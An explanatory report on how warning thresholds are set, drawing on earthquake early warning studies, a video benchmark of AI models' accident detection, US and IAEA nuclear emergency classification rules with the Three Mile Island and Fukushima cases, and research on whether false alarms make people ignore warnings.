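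Moving the stock today costs 1 whatever happens. If the owner waits, there is no cost unless the flood is coming, which has probability *p*. In that case the owner pays 1 to save what is left to save and loses the rest, so the expected cost of waiting is

*p* × (1 + 20 × (1 − *s*))

The owner should act today if this exceeds 1. If acting tomorrow would save nothing, the owner would not pay for it, and the expected cost is 20*p*.

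| Share of the loss that acting tomorrow still prevents | Expected cost of waiting | Act today if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20*p* | 5% |
| Half | 11*p* | 9% |
| 90% | 3*p* | 33% |
| All | *p* | Wait for certainty |

The first row is the static break-even probability, C/L. At a 10% chance of flood, waiting a day costs 2 on average if it is then too late to act, but only 0.3 if the owner can still save 90% of the stock. The size of the loss is the same in every row, but the threshold changes with how much protection the owner gives up by waiting.

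The threshold also depends on how good tomorrow's evidence is. If there is no news tomorrow, waiting has no advantage and the threshold returns to 5%. With imperfect news, it falls in between. The threshold is also lower if the owner can partly undo the action. If the owner could recover half the cost of moving by cancelling tomorrow, the 33% in the third row would fall to 20%.

A series of short delays can do much more harm than any one of them seems to. Suppose people keep postponing a decision because they expect to be certain soon, and each day's wait loses a tenth of the protection still available. After a week, acting would prevent less than half of the loss it could have prevented at first. A fixed deadline for deciding, like the one nuclear plants work under, limits this damage.

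### Earthquake early warning

In an earthquake, the evidence that shaking will be strong arrives at almost the same time as the shaking. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much warning an ideal system could give. Their system detects the earthquake at once, always knows its position and current size, and sends alerts without delay. It cannot know at the start how large the earthquake will become, because earlier studies had found that small and large earthquakes begin alike, but it can estimate the final size halfway through. They also assumed that earthquakes grow very fast. Real systems will therefore usually give less warning than they calculated.

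The researchers first worked out how large an earthquake must be to cause each level of shaking at each distance. They then estimated how long after an earthquake starts it is possible to tell that it will be that large. Finally, they compared this time with the arrival of the main shaking waves, which travel at about 3.5 km a second. In 48,841 recordings from 1,875 earthquakes, strong shaking came later than the start of these waves in only 10–20% of cases, so users can seldom count on extra time.

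Shaking is given here as a percentage of the acceleration of gravity, where 2% is light and 20% is very strong. At 100 km, the system can predict light shaking about 4 seconds after the earthquake starts, and the main waves arrive after nearly 29 seconds, which leaves about 25 seconds of warning. A user 65 km away who wants an alert only when shaking will exceed 10% gets about 1 second of warning, because the system needs about 18 seconds to recognise a large enough earthquake and the waves arrive after about 19 seconds.

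Minson and colleagues also simulated a case that should favour early warning, a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south towards San Francisco.

| San Francisco gets an alert when the predicted shaking reaches | Warning time |
|---|---|
| 2% of gravity | 48 seconds |
| 5% of gravity | 33 seconds |
| 10% of gravity | 19 seconds |
| 20% of gravity | 8 seconds |

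The alert at the 20% threshold goes out 67 seconds after the earthquake begins. At 20 seconds the earthquake has reached magnitude 7, but the predicted shaking in San Francisco is still only 2%. An earthquake at this stage is more likely to stop than to grow to magnitude 8, so most alerts at the lowest threshold would be false for a user who suffers damage only from very strong shaking.

Whether to accept these false alarms depends on the cost of acting. In 2019, Minson and colleagues considered a user for whom damage costs 100 times as much as protection. Their study ignored the time an earthquake takes to grow. Alerting at a 50% probability of damage reduced the user's total costs by 28%. Alerting at 5% reduced them by 80%, although 79% of the alerts were false. A low threshold also gives people more time, as the 2018 results showed. Someone who only has to take cover can gain from low-threshold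 alerts, while a factory with an expensive shutdown may gain little from either threshold.

Marcou and colleagues replayed real recordings of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through a real algorithm, and their results support the case for low thresholds. When the threshold was weak or light shaking, some places that later had strong to severe shaking would have received up to 20–30 seconds of warning. All these results are for systems that first estimate the size of the earthquake. Methods that predict shaking directly from shaking already recorded nearby may be faster, but Minson and colleagues did not test them.

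### AI models that watch for accidents

In an earthquake, a lower threshold gives useful extra time because the early evidence contains some information about what is coming. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of AI models that watch video for signs of an accident. It used 481 videos that end in an accident and 259 safe ones. The accidents happen on roads, in homes and other everyday settings, in healthcare and in industry. For each accident video, people marked the first frame in which the danger was visible and the frame in which the accident began. In one example, a car ahead brakes 1.5 seconds before a cyclist is hit.

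The researchers tested 13 models this way. Each model received short, overlapping pieces of video, without access to later footage. A first warning was on time if it came after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident. A first warning that came before the danger was visible counted as too early.

Each of the 13 models gave its first warning on time in between 9% and 31% of the accident videos. The more sensitive models missed fewer accidents, but most of their additional warnings came too early. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave some warning at least a second before the accident in 93.6% of the videos. Its first warning was on time in 30.8%, and it was both on time and identified the right danger in only 20.0%, the highest share of any model. Models that did better on this strictest measure also tended to give warnings in more of the safe videos (a correlation of 0.64).

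Results varied greatly with the setting. In everyday scenes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave its first warning on time in 56.2% of accident videos and gave a false warning in 22.7% of safe ones. In driving scenes, those rates were 6.2% and 81.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a fall or a fire at home looks unusual, while the seconds before a collision look much like ordinary traffic.

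The delay formula helps explain why greater sensitivity did not solve the problem. The models checked the video every 0.3 seconds, so a danger visible for 1.5 seconds allows about five checks. To detect it within five checks with only one false alarm an hour, a model would need a D of about 1.9, which corresponds to a shift of nearly two standard deviations. If the model can barely distinguish dangerous traffic from safe traffic, D is close to zero. Lowering the threshold then produces more warnings at all times, and few of them occur during the 1.5 seconds when the danger is visible.

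The scores may understate how reasonable some of the early warnings were. When the start of the danger was unclear, the annotators chose a later frame, so a model could lose credit for noticing a faint early sign. An early warning might also make a driver more careful. But Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 38.9 false warnings in each safe driving video, so a driver would have little reason to react to the next one.

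The test also gave the models as much time as they needed to process each piece of video. Among first warnings that came between the first sign of danger and the accident, the median lead time was 1.7 seconds. In May 2026, the fastest model typically took 3.5 seconds to respond, so in live use most of these warnings would have arrived after the accident.

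## How do nuclear plants decide when to declare an emergency?

US nuclear plants set their alert thresholds in advance, as written emergency action levels. Each level is an observable plant condition, such as an instrument reading or the loss of a power supply, that requires the site to declare a given class of emergency. Staff on shift compare what they see with the list. The people who wrote the list have already weighed the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed emergency, so staff don't have to do so during an accident.

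The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every plant to have a scheme for deciding when to declare an emergency. The usual template is NEI 99-01, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Each plant adapts the template to its own design and instruments, then submits the result to the NRC for approval.

### The four classes of emergency

The classes below follow NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, a draft of the latest revision of the template.

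| Class | State of the plant | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be deteriorating, but no release that needs an outside response is likely | Operations staff prepare to respond, and the plant notifies the authorities |
| Alert | Safety has deteriorated substantially, or may have | Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities receive regular information |
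| Site Area Emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Response centres fill, monitoring teams go out, and people needed for an evacuation go to their posts |
| General Emergency | The core is melting or badly damaged, or soon will be, and the containment building may fail | Authorities begin protective actions planned in advance |

Each emergency class includes separate conditions for hostile attacks. Much of the work in the lower classes is preparation, so that an evacuation can start quickly if the situation at the plant gets worse. In a General Emergency, the plant must recommend that people in part of the surrounding planning zone take shelter or leave. State and local authorities then decide what to tell the public, according to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual Chapter 4.12 Emergency Action Levels*.

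### One declaration, step by step

Under the latest template, a plant declares an Alert when its reactor loses cooling water through a leak that operators cannot isolate and the emergency cooling pumps have to start.

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | The instruments show the condition |
| 3:15 | The shift manager declares an Alert |
| 3:30 | The plant has told the state and county authorities |
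| 4:15 | The plant has told the NRC |

The first 15 minutes start when the indication is available to qualified staff, even if nobody has noticed it yet. In that time the shift manager has to confirm that the reading is genuine, for example by checking a second instrument, and find the matching level on the list. Meanwhile, the manager's small crew may be trying to stop the leak. Later, larger teams in separate emergency centres take over the classification.

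The plant notifies states and counties before the NRC because they are the ones who can protect the public. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, the notice may reach them half an hour after the first sign of trouble. The deadlines are upper limits, and the shift manager must declare an emergency as soon as the correct emergency class is clear.

Some levels depend on a calculation or a laboratory result. For those, the 15 minutes start only when the result is ready, and the NRC expects staff to finish the analysis in a "reasonable" time. A slow analysis can therefore delay the declaration for a long time without breaching the 15-minute rule.

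### How the levels are built

Each level begins with an initiating condition, a general description of something that belongs in one of the four classes. The emergency action level then gives the exact sign by which staff at that plant will recognise it. NEI (2024), in a summary of changes to the template, gives the wording and many of the values. Two of the ladders run as follows:

| | Unusual Event | Alert | Site Area Emergency | General Emergency |
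|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected dose beyond the site from a release of gas | No level | 10 millirem | 100 millirem | 1,000 millirem |
| Power to the emergency circuits while the reactor is hot | All off-site power lost for 15 minutes | Only one source left for 15 minutes | All AC power lost for 15 minutes | All AC and vital battery power lost for 15 minutes |

The top dose, 1,000 millirem or 10 millisieverts, is the lower end of the range at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises protecting the public. The Alert level is 1% of that, about what an American receives from natural sources in 12 days. Plants calculate in advance which readings on their radiation monitors correspond to these doses. Those calculations assume a particular mix of radioactive material and particular weather, so staff should use a dose estimate based on actual conditions if they have one.

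Many levels apply only if the condition lasts for a set time. Waiting 15 minutes screens out brief power interruptions, much as a higher CUSUM threshold screens out chance readings, but it also delays the warning. The time allowed for classification starts when the wait does, so a plant that loses all AC power at 3:00 should declare by about 3:15, or sooner if it becomes clear that the power will not return in time.

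Another group of levels concerns the three barriers that keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed system that holds the cooling water, and the containment building. A table lists the signs that each barrier is lost or potentially lost. For example, staff treat the cladding as lost when radioactivity in the cooling water corresponds to failure of more than 2% of it. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common US type, they treat the coolant system as lost when the water is no longer safely below its boiling point. They then combine the results:

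- An Alert requires the loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system.
- A Site Area Emergency requires the loss or potential loss of any two barriers.
- A General Emergency requires the loss of two barriers and at least the potential loss of the third.

Apart from this table, meeting several levels for the same class usually does not raise the emergency to a higher class, so two separate conditions that each call for an Alert still make an Alert. This rule is quick to apply, but several moderate problems can together be more dangerous than any one of them. The shift manager can use judgement to allow for this, because each of the four classes includes a level for any other condition that, in the manager's view, fits the definition of the class.

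### Why staff do not wait for a measured release

Radioactivity measured outside the plant is stronger evidence of danger than a pump failure inside it, but it would often come too late. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets international safety standards, and its *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024) suggests ten hours as a reasonable time for authorities to carry out the first steps of an evacuation. That figure is based on discussions with experts from several countries. In the previous section's terms, people who wait for a measured release lose most of the protection of an early evacuation, so the probability that justifies acting is low.

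US rules require plants to base their emergency action levels on conditions inside the plant as well as on radiation monitoring, according to the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025). Under the barrier table, a plant can reach a General Emergency while the projected dose still points to a lower class, if the fuel and the coolant system have failed and the containment is under threat. The dose projection may assume that the containment building leaks no more than its design allows, but the building already holds a large amount of radioactive material and enough pressure or heat to drive it out.

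Studies of accident risk also influenced the levels. They found that a long loss of all AC power adds greatly to the risk of core damage at many plants, which is why 15 minutes without it is enough for a Site Area Emergency. They also found it hard to predict whether the containment will hold once the core is badly damaged, so NEI does not consider an intact containment enough reason to hold back a General Emergency.

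### Short-lived conditions and retractions

NEI acknowledges that underestimating an accident endangers workers and the public, and that overestimating it can cause harm during an evacuation. Several rules are meant to avoid unnecessary declarations.

Plants don't declare an emergency when a reading briefly crosses a threshold during a normal response, for instance while valves are moving. They also don't have to declare one if an operator corrects the problem before the shift manager has finished classifying it. In NEI's example, the reactor shuts down and the backup pumps that should feed water to the steam generators fail to start. The loss of cooling calls for an Alert, but the plant doesn't need to declare one for that condition if an operator starts the pumps by hand in time.

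This exception could tempt a crew to classify slowly in the hope of fixing the fault first. NEI warns that the 15 minutes are not a "grace period" for repairs. But an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a crew was assessing the fault carefully or delaying on purpose, especially if the repair succeeds.

If staff discover that the plant had met the conditions for an emergency but has since recovered, they don't declare one. They report the event to the NRC within an hour of the discovery and inform the state and local authorities. A plant can retract its emergency notice if the declaration turns out to have been unnecessary, but the NRC can still inspect how staff responded.

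### How the NRC scores classifications

The NRC tracks how often staff classify events, notify authorities and recommend protective actions both accurately and on time. It counts drills and exercises as well as real events, over two years. A plant whose success rate falls below 90% faces extra inspection. Classifying an event higher than the plant's approved levels require counts as a failure, as does classifying it too low or too late.

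Inspectors judge each decision by the information staff had at the time. A declaration can count as a success even if the plant later retracts it, and a missed declaration still counts as a failure if the fault turns out to be harmless. This removes one reason to delay, since a manager who follows the emergency action levels is not marked down for a false alarm.

The success rate counts every error equally, although missing a General Emergency could do far more harm than declaring an Unusual Event unnecessarily. The NRC assesses the seriousness of individual violations separately.

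### What Revision 7 changed

NEI published Revision 7 of the template in September 2024, and the NRC endorsed it on 25 September 2025. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2025), the official notice of the endorsement, says plants generally do not have to comply with the guide. A plant can keep its existing scheme, so different versions will remain in use. The utility Southern Nuclear met with the NRC in June 2025 to discuss moving from Revision 6 to Revision 7 (NRC, *Summary of June 5, 2025, Observation Pre-Submittal Meeting held with Southern Nuclear*, 2025).

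Most of the important changes raise the threshold for minor events. Under Revision 6, each of the following called for an Unusual Event, and under Revision 7 none of them does by itself:

- a release at more than twice the plant's permitted limit for an hour
- a leak from the coolant system above a set rate for 15 minutes
- a tornado strike inside the plant's protected area
- a failed automatic shutdown, followed at once by a successful manual one

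NEI also moved some conditions down from Alert to Unusual Event, such as toxic gas that blocks access to equipment needed for normal operation. It argues mainly that plants can handle these events with their ordinary procedures and will declare a higher class if the consequences become serious. This is reasonable where the protective response would add nothing, but outside authorities lose some early notice. NEI refers to operating experience but does not estimate how many declarations the changes would prevent, or how often they would delay the response to a real emergency.

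Other changes improve the evidence staff use to declare an emergency. Radiation monitors inside the containment can pick up radiation from nearby pipes even when nothing is leaking. Before staff count a high reading as a sign that the coolant system is lost, they must now also see a second indication of a leak, such as an uncontrolled fall in the water level. This should prevent false alarms, although a fault in the second instrument could now hide a real leak.

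NEI also removed some levels that staff could not check in time. One Alert level required a sample of contaminated water, which could take several hours to collect and analyse. In another case, many plants' temporary instruments could not measure the specified water level during shutdown, so NEI replaced it with the loss of cooling flow, which operators can see in the control room.

### How the IAEA's guidance differs

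The IAEA's four classes are alert, facility emergency, site area emergency and general emergency. None of them is equivalent to the Unusual Event. A facility emergency covers events that need protective action on the site but not outside it. The IAEA's guidance represents expert opinion, not a consensus of all member states.

| | US template, Revision 7 | IAEA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown fails but manual shutdown works | No emergency | Alert |
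| Barrier failures that require a general emergency | Two barriers lost and the third lost or potentially lost | Fuel and coolant system lost, whatever the state of the containment |
| Projected dose that requires a general emergency | 10 millisieverts | National limit, with 100 millisieverts in seven days as the suggested value |

The IAEA suggests that a plant declare a general emergency when its fuel and coolant system have failed, even if the containment seems sound. This is a lower threshold than the US one. However, the IAEA's suggested dose threshold is ten times the US value, though each country sets its own. A plant that followed the IAEA's suggestions could therefore declare earlier than a US plant in some accidents and later in others.

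The IAEA also asks staff to declare an emergency class as soon as they expect the plant to meet its conditions, for example when they see that the last working pump will soon run out of water. Declaring early gives more lead time, but it depends on a forecast, and two crews may disagree more easily about a forecast than about an instrument reading.

### When the threshold itself is wrong

A physicist or engineer can make the error before the accident by writing the wrong number on the list. *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness* (Lochbaum, 2016), a post for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, collected violations that the NRC had found at US plants over roughly the previous decade.

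At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, two levels specified more radiation than the monitors could display, so staff could never have seen the plant reach them. The NRC penalised the owner in 2008, but its inspectors found the same mistake at Prairie Island in Minnesota in 2010 and at Crystal River in Florida in 2011. At Crystal River it affected a level for a General Emergency, the highest class. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, a calculation error made a General Emergency threshold too low, so staff could have declared one without good reason. The NRC penalised that owner as well.

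Some of the emergency action levels at River Bend in Louisiana depended on earthquake sensors that were out of service at times in 2004 and 2005, and staff had not arranged an adequate substitute. When such sensors are unavailable, Revision 7 allows staff to declare an Unusual Event if they feel the ground shake and confirm the earthquake by other means.

Measuring how quickly a crew responds would not reveal any of these faults. Plants can find them only by checking the numbers against the instruments. Lochbaum's list is a selection of violations, so it shows that such errors recur but not how common they are.

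### When staff misread or misapply a sound threshold

Lochbaum also describes cases where the list was usable and the staff were at fault. In July 2004, workers at Perry in Ohio took 2 hours and 40 minutes to assess whether radiation readings called for a Site Area Emergency, though they had only 15 minutes to do so. During a February 2006 drill at Surry in Virginia, the emergency manager declared a Site Area Emergency when the levels did not support that class.

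The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania involved both kinds of failure. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened and then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They also misread a high water level in one part of the system as a sign that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

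| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | The pumps stop and the relief valve sticks open |
| About 4:06 | Steam is forming in the cooling water |
| 6:22 | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak |
| Shortly before 7:00 | After radiation alarms, the plant declares a site emergency |
| 7:24 | The plant declares a general emergency |

The plant's emergency plan at the time relied heavily on radiation readings, and the alarms sounded only after the core had begun to break up. Under Revision 7, the steam would have counted as the loss of the coolant system and called for an Alert within minutes. But a better list would have helped only if the crew had believed the instruments. Pressure and temperature readings already showed that the water was boiling, and nobody drew that conclusion. The plant's computer was also programmed to print question marks in place of core temperatures above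 about 700°F (370°C).

Two days later, officials made the opposite error. A helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a plant chimney. NRC staff far from the site took this as support for their estimate of the dose rate on the ground and recommended an evacuation. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. A later survey for the NRC estimated that 144,000 people within 15 miles left. The containment had held, and the average dose to people in the area was about 1 millirem.

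### Fukushima Daiichi

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan tested every step in getting a warning from the control room to the public. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded the backup generators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:46 p.m. | The earthquake strikes |
| 3:37–3:41 | The tsunami knocks out AC power, and Units 1 and 2 also lose battery power |
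| 3:42 | The operator, TEPCO, reports the loss of AC power to the government |
| 4:45 | TEPCO reports that it cannot confirm that emergency cooling water is reaching Units 1 and 2 |
| 7:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency |
| 8:50 | Fukushima Prefecture orders people within 2 km to leave |
| 9:23 | The national government orders people within 3 km to leave |

TEPCO sent its first report within minutes. It withdrew the second report for Unit 1 when a gauge briefly showed the water level again, and reissued it soon after 5:00 when the reading disappeared. Under Revision 6 of the US template, a plant would have reached the level for a General Emergency at about 3:56, after 15 minutes without AC or battery power. That comparison uses hindsight, because Revision 6 dates from November 2012.

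The longest delay came after the second report. Japanese law required the government to declare an emergency once it had confirmed such a report, but more than two hours passed while officials briefed the prime minister and answered questions about the legal basis. A more sensitive threshold at the plant would not have prevented this delay, because the government was slow to apply the existing one.

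The prefecture issued the first evacuation order nearly five hours after the plant would have reached the US level, almost half the ten hours the IAEA allows for an evacuation. Radiation at the site boundary began to rise before dawn the next day. The government extended the evacuation to 10 km at 5:44 a.m. and to 20 km that evening, after a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1.

Misreadings also continued inside the plant. That night a gauge showed the water level in Unit 1 above the top of the fuel, although the core had been uncovered for hours. Staff who trusted the gauge would have thought the fuel was still safe.

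### The harm an unnecessary evacuation can do

Fukushima was a real emergency, but the harm from its evacuation shows what a needless General Emergency declaration could do if authorities responded in the same way.

Japan's parliamentary commission found that at least 60 patients from hospitals within 20 km of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had died by the end of March 2011 in connection with the evacuation. Some spent many hours on buses without medical care. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura et al., 2013) covers five homes in the city of Minamisoma, where residents died at about 2.7 times the earlier rate after the accident. The distance travelled made little difference, but the increase varied greatly between homes, and one had no clear increase, which suggests that much of the harm came from how staff and authorities carried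 out the moves.

Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the indirect effects of the disaster. That total includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so it overstates the toll of the nuclear evacuation alone.

Murakami and colleagues (2015) compared the two risks in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* They studied 191 residents and 184 staff at three homes and estimated how many days of life the group would lose under each course of action.

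| Course of action | Days of life lost |
|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation, as happened (residents only) | 11,000 |
| Staying, with a dose of 100 millisieverts each | 5,800 |
| Staying, with a dose of 20 millisieverts each | 1,100 |
| Staying for three months before a planned move | 27 |

The rapid evacuation shortened the residents' lives by an average of 58 days. The first three figures imply a break-even probability above 100%, meaning that the evacuation would have been the wrong choice for these homes even if staff had been certain that everyone would otherwise receive 100 millisieverts. The last figure counts only radiation, so it assumes that a planned move would cause no deaths. These results apply to frail people moved in a hurry, and healthy adults would face much less risk from leaving.

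Even a correct declaration can lead to the wrong action for some people. The IAEA says evacuation may not be justified for a release likely to begin within about ten hours and last less than about eight hours, especially in bad weather or where roads are damaged. It advises against moving people from hospitals and nursing homes in that situation. Authorities can keep the threshold for declaring a General Emergency low if they choose between evacuation and shelter separately for each group.

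## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

The "cry wolf" hypothesis holds that each false alarm from a warning service makes people less likely to act on the next alert. It is named after Aesop's fable, in which villagers ignore a shepherd boy's warning about a real wolf because his earlier warnings were false. If the hypothesis is right, the original cost rule sets the threshold too low, because it counts only the immediate cost of a false alarm.

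The proposed mechanism is ordinary learning. A driver who cannot see ice on the road has to judge an alert by what followed earlier ones. After several alerts with no ice, the driver expects the next to be false too, and has learned that ignoring an alert usually does no harm.

This learning isn't necessarily harmful. If the road service alerts only when the chance of ice is above the driver's own break-even probability, the driver is better off acting on every alert, even when 98% of alerts are false. False alarms weaken a well-set warning only if acting is a greater burden on people than the service assumed, or if they misjudge how useful the alerts are.

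### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, as when a road crew salts after every alert. Reliance means carrying on as normal while the alarm is silent, as when the crew stays at home on nights without an alert and doesn't check the road.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance, which is people's willingness to act on an alert, because they lower the share of alerts that are real. Misses lower the share of silent periods that are safe, so they mainly reduce reliance, the willingness to assume all is well when there is no alert. A crew that has found ice on a night with no alert may start driving out to check the road, even if it still trusts every alert.

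When events are rare, people get much less practice at noticing misses. At the road station, where ice follows 100 of 100,000 checks, a system that missed half the ice would still be right 99.95% of the times it stayed silent. The crew could work for months without seeing a miss, while false alarms came every few days.

The two kinds of trust are not fully separate. An experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested the distinction, and some later experiments supported it. But Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, also cite experiments in which false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. People may form one opinion of the whole device and apply it both when an alarm sounds and when none does.

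### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz found strong false alarm effects in a long series of experiments, published in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with a shock and measured both their fear and what they did to protect themselves. In one design, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then changed the instructions about when they could decide, to test whether false alarms affected fear and protective behaviour separately. The threat was artificial, but Breznitz thought the subject was too complicated to study in its natural setting.

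In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) interrupted 138 students with alarms while they worked on another task. The share of alarms that were true was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms produces more errors than the best fixed policy. If 70% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes one from another, someone who acts on all of them is right 70% of the time, while someone who acts on a random 70% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

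Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarms. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the system's record, so they knew how reliable the alarms were.

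By the end, students for whom at least 70% of alarms were true acted on almost all of their alarms, while those for whom 10% were true acted on about 16%. Of the 35 students in the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 acted on some, and three acted on nearly all.

This is a strong cry-wolf effect, but ignoring the alarms was the best policy in the groups where only 10% or 30% of them were true. A correct response earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so false alarms and misses were penalized equally, and responding was worthwhile only if an alarm was more than 50% likely to be true. The experiment doesn't show what the students would have done if the penalty for a miss had been 200 times as large. Bliss also varied the urgency of the alarms, but this changed response rates only modestly, which suggests that people may not adjust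 enough when the stakes rise.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let students check each alarm against other data before responding, and the students left far fewer alarms unanswered. This remained true when checking took more effort, but adding another task to the students' workload affected the result.

### Weather decisions with and without probabilities

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied a case where ignoring the alerts was a mistake. Students managed road salting over 60 winter nights. Salt cost $1,000 a night and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so the break-even probability of freezing was 20%. A computer aid recommended salting whenever the probability of freezing reached a threshold, which varied between groups.

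The compliance score below compares the students' decisions with those of students who had no aid. A score of 1 means the advice had no influence.

| Threshold for recommending salt | Recommendations that were false alarms | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

As false alarms became rarer, students' trust rose, which fits the hypothesis. Their compliance rose at first and then fell, perhaps because the aid with the highest threshold missed too many freezes. Students could therefore express more trust in an aid without following it more often.

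Half the students with an aid also saw the probability of freezing, which helped more than raising the threshold did. At the 20% threshold, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991. The best possible was $920. Among students who saw no probabilities, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change cost, trust or compliance.

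The false alarm ratio in this experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%, so a larger change might have had more effect. Stated probabilities also had a drawback in an earlier version of the task, where salting was the better choice if the chance of freezing was above 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, possibly because a figure like 20% can sound too low to act on.

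### Tornado warnings

National trends in US tornado warnings cannot show whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Detection, false alarms and lead time changed together, so any change in the number of deaths could have come from any of the three. After 2012, for example, false alarms and advance warnings both became rarer, and lead times shortened. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters had raised their warning threshold while their skill stayed the same.

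Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes did more harm in parts of the country with a higher false alarm ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The effect was about as large as that of lead time, so accepting more false alarms to warn earlier, or warning later to reduce false alarms, might save no lives overall.

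Casualties are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings. Places where storms are hard to forecast may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and the study could adjust only for measured differences.

In a 2006 study summarised by Black and Ashley (2011), Simmons and Sutter also found that lead times of up to about 15 minutes reduced casualties, but longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. One possible reason is that people who see no tornado soon after a correct warning decide it was false, and may stop heeding it before the tornado arrives.

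For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. The interviews took place within weeks of each event. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio over the previous three years were less likely to have taken protective action. In their model, a ratio ten points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

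Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarms to protective behaviour, but they urged caution. Only 11% of the sampled households took part. The 804 participants lived in 17 counties, so there were at most 17 false alarm ratios to compare, and some other difference between the counties could have produced the result.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act, the opposite of what the cry-wolf hypothesis predicts. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings notice more false alarms and also act on more warnings.

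Studies of hurricanes and floods have also mostly found that false alarms have little or no effect, according to Trainor and colleagues' review. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk*, a survey on weather emergencies in general, did not find that people who had experienced false alarms took the danger less seriously.

### Why the results differ

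People often don't know how many warnings are false. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Neither that study nor one by Lim and colleagues found that the actual ratio reliably predicted people's beliefs about it. The National Weather Service doesn't announce that a warning was false or send residents its yearly figures.

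This makes Trainor and colleagues' main result harder to explain. The actual false-alarm ratio predicted behaviour, but the ratio people perceived did not. Residents may respond to experiences that they don't count or remember as false alarms. Or the actual ratio may be correlated with some other feature of the county that affects behaviour.

The public also defines false alarms differently from forecasters. About 41% of those interviewed described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen. Another 35% described it as a warning without good cause, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. About 7% described it as a siren test or a malfunction. People who think a failed forecast was reasonable have less reason to ignore the next warning.

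Near misses widen the gap between the official false-alarm count and people's experience. If a tornado passes just outside the warned area, the warning officially counts as a false alarm, but nearby residents may see the damage as proof of the danger. A warning can also count as correct because a tornado touched down in one corner of the warned area, even though a family at the other end sheltered and saw nothing.

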